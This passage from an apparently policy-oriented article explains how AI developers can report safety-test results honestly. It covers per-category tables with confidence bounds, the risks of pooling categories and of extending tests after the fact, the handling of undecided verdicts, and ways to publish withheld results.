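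Their measure of uplift, performance with AI divided by performance without it, needs care when few people succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability and needs the highest scrutiny. In a trial with 25 people per group, one success with AI and none without would trigger that warning. Yet if AI had no effect, a lone success would fall in the AI group half the time. The developer should report both counts and the interval for the difference, here about −10 to +20 percentage points. It could still investigate how that person succeeded.

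### One row per planned category

A developer can combine these proposals in a table with one row for each category it planned to test. It should set the list of categories and their thresholds before testing starts. Each row contains the number of tests, the number of harmful outputs, the interval, the smallest detectable rate, the threshold, a verdict and what the developer will do as a result.

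The verdict depends on where the interval lies relative to the threshold.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Below threshold | The upper bound is below the threshold |
| Above threshold | The lower bound is above the threshold |
| Undecided | The threshold lies between the two bounds |
| Not tested | The developer planned the category but has no usable test of it |

A row can be marked "below threshold" only if the test measures the harm in question and has detected a positive control, meaning a model known to be dangerous. If the test misses the control, a clean result is undecided, however low its upper bound. The row should then say that the test was unsuitable, so that nobody assumes more of the same prompts would help.

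This example uses an invented chatbot with a 1% threshold in every category. The bounds are one-sided at 95%, and the smallest detectable rate is the lowest rate that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output.

| Category | Harmful outputs | Bounds | Smallest detectable rate | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0 of 2,000 | 0% to 0.15% | 0.15% | Below threshold | Release; repeat the test after any major update |
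| Manipulation | 0 of 60 | 0% to 4.9% | 4.9% | Undecided | Run more prompts before release |
| Harassment | 9 of 300 | 1.6% to 5.2% | 1.0% | Above threshold | Fix and retest before release |
| Self-harm | None run | None | None | Not tested | Test before release, or block the topic |

Fraud and manipulation both have an observed failure rate of 0%, so a conventional table would show them as equally good. But the bounds show that the manipulation rate could be almost five times the threshold.

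For a clean run, the smallest detectable rate equals the upper bound, because both come from the equation behind the rule of three. But the developer can calculate the smallest detectable rate before the test and use it for planning. Here, the calculation shows that 60 prompts could never establish a manipulation rate below 1%. The developer can also work out in advance which verdict each possible result would give.

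| Prompts | Below 1% | Undecided | Above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Impossible | 0 to 2 failures | 3 or more |
| 300 | 0 failures | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 2,000 | 0 to 12 failures | 13 to 28 | 29 or more |

If a developer publishes such a table before testing, it can't reinterpret an awkward count afterwards. Outsiders can also see whether the test had any chance of showing that the model was safe. The counts in the table assume that the prompts are independent.

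### When pooling is acceptable

Together, the three tested categories had 9 harmful outputs in 2,360 prompts, a pooled rate of 0.4% with an upper bound of about 0.7%. The chatbot appears to pass on the pooled rate because 85% of the prompts were about fraud, even though harassment is clearly above the threshold, manipulation is undecided and self-harm was not tested. Adding another 10,000 fraud prompts with no harmful outputs would lower the upper bound to about 0.13% without making the chatbot any better at handling harassment.

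A pooled figure is still useful when someone needs an overall rate, such as how often the chatbot fails across all its ordinary traffic. The developer should decide to pool before it sees the results, weight each category by its share of real use, and print the separate rows beside the total. Each row should keep its own verdict, whatever the pooled result.

The same rule applies to small groups that seem alike. Suppose the chatbot has no failures in 60 prompts in each of five languages. If the languages get equal weight, the pooled result of 0 in 300 shows that the *average* failure rate is below 1%. One language could still have a rate of nearly 5% while the other four have almost none. A partially pooled estimate can help a reader judge how likely this is, as long as the report shows the raw count beside it.

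### What an undecided verdict requires

A developer that marks a result "undecided" should have to choose between more testing, a precaution and a review on a set date, and name its choice in the same row. Otherwise it could release the model and never return to the question.

Developers should test more by default when the test is automated and takes few resources. In the manipulation example, another 240 clean prompts would bring the total to 300 and lower the upper bound to just below 1%. However, the developer has to fix the final number of prompts in advance or use a sequential test. Suppose it plans to pass the chatbot after 299 clean prompts, but sees a failure and extends the test to 473 prompts, where one failure is allowed, and then to 628, where two are. If the chatbot's true failure rate is exactly 1%, it has about a 5% chance of passing under any one of these rules, but about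 a 9% chance if the developer tries all three in turn.

When collecting more data would be slow, expensive or dangerous, the developer should take the same precautions as for a model above the threshold. This approach is close to Google DeepMind's "cannot rule out" rule and makes most sense for severe harms.

A dated review is the weakest option and is suitable only for harms that people can reverse. The row should name the missing evidence, the person responsible, the deadline and what happens if the deadline passes. The natural default is that the precaution takes effect. The obsolescence criteria that Staufer and colleagues propose provide a second trigger. If the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools before the deadline, the review should happen then. A "below threshold" verdict should also expire after such changes.

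An untested category needs the same choice. The developer may have a better excuse for an undecided result, because it ran a test, but users face an unknown risk in both cases.

### Wording the summary

Most readers will see only the summary, so it should cover every row. For the invented chatbot, it could read: "We planned to test four categories. Fraud is below our 1% threshold and harassment is above it. We do not yet know about manipulation, and we have not tested self-harm." We avoid technical labels here because plain language worked better in the experiment on medical summaries.

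The summary should not give an overall verdict better than the worst row. If it uses a phrase like "no evidence of harm", it should give the number of tests and the upper bound in the same sentence. The developer should use "comparable" or "no difference" only if an equivalence test supports the claim.

Two claims from recent reports, Google DeepMind's on cyber attacks and Anthropic's on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, can be rewritten in this format with little change in length.

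| Published claim | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Preliminary results "confirm" that Gemini 3 Pro is below the critical capability level. | Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 simulated attacks. It might still complete up to 21% of similar ones, so this test alone does not settle whether it has reached the level. |
| Mythos 5.1 and its predecessor perform comparably overall. | Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately 6 points more often than its predecessor. The true difference could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 26 points better, so we do not know whether they perform alike. |

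The rewritten claims are less reassuring, but they don't suggest that either model is dangerous. They also make clear that the developer's next step is to run more challenges in the first case and more conversations in the second.

### Objections

Many rows would be undecided at first. Suppose each of the 112 cells in Anthropic's test of harmful requests has a true failure rate of 0.1%, well below a 1% threshold, and the company runs 299 prompts in each. About 29 cells would still be undecided, because a single failure prevents a pass. Readers who see 29 undecided rows may stop paying attention to any of them.

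The developer could reduce the number of undecided rows by running more prompts. With 2,000 prompts per cell, a model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass in a given cell 79% of the time, compared with 22% for 299 prompts. That would take 224,000 prompts in total, which is a lot but far fewer than the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's deployment simulations. The developer could also use fewer, broader categories, as long as it chooses them before the test. Some rows would still be accurately reported as undecided.

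Testing many categories would produce few false alarms, because a category gets an "above" verdict only if its failure rate in the sample is well above the threshold. A category with a true failure rate of 0.5% would need at least seven failures in 300 prompts, which has a probability of about 0.1%. Across 112 such categories, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%.

False reassurance is the larger problem, and whether it needs a correction depends on the claim. Suppose a developer says that all ten of its categories are below their thresholds. If that is false, at least one category is at or above its threshold, and that category had at most a 5% chance of passing. The developer therefore has at most a 5% chance of making the claim wrongly, even without a correction. But if the developer highlights whichever categories pass, the chance of at least one error rises with the number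 of categories. With ten categories exactly at their thresholds, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. A developer that wants to highlight individual passes should use a stricter bound for each.

**Developers would choose thresholds they can pass.** If the chatbot's developer had raised its threshold from 1% to 6%, all three tested categories would have been below it. No table can prevent this, but printing the counts and bounds lets readers apply their own threshold. The developer should also register the thresholds with an outside body before testing, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend, and explain why it chose them.

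Kaur's template makes that explanation more specific. The developer states how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, and how likely it thought danger was before the test. Multiplying the two gives the strength of evidence it needs:

required likelihood ratio = (cost of a wrong release ÷ cost of a needless delay) × prior odds of danger

With even prior odds and a wrong release weighted 100 times as heavily, the developer needs 915 clean prompts at the 1% threshold, as in the section on red-teaming. If it claims that the prior odds of danger were 1 to 20, the ratio falls from 100 to 5 and it needs 320 clean prompts. A developer can easily reduce the number of prompts it needs by claiming confidence in its own model, so it should have to report the odds it assumed.

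The format would add little cost for automated tests, because it mostly requires developers to publish numbers they already have. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that many criteria take only a few sentences. The main expense is uplift trials. If 5% of novices succeed at a task without AI, a trial needs about 76 people per group for 95% power to detect a fivefold increase, but about 715 per group to detect a doubling. Few developers will pay for the larger trial before every release.

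Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and the results of older trials, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set limit. Such predictions would be very uncertain for now because there have been so few trials. They are a reasonable way to decide which trial to run next, but a developer shouldn't use one to change an undecided row to "below threshold".

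ISED advises evaluators to share dangerous test questions and attack methods only with people who need them, such as the developer or a government institute. It also recommends keeping part of a test private so that future models can't train on the answers. Evaluators can do both and still publish the number of prompts, the number of failures and the bounds.

Sometimes the verdict itself is sensitive, because a developer that announces its safeguards fail in one category tells attackers where to start. The developer should normally fix the problem before release, so that the published row describes the repaired model. If it has to withhold a result, the row should stay in the table with the words "result withheld" and a statement from an independent body that has seen the data, as STREAM allows for sensitive details. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep registered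 plans in restricted-access repositories. The same institutes could confirm that a withheld row exists and that the developer set its threshold in advance and has taken the action the verdict requires.
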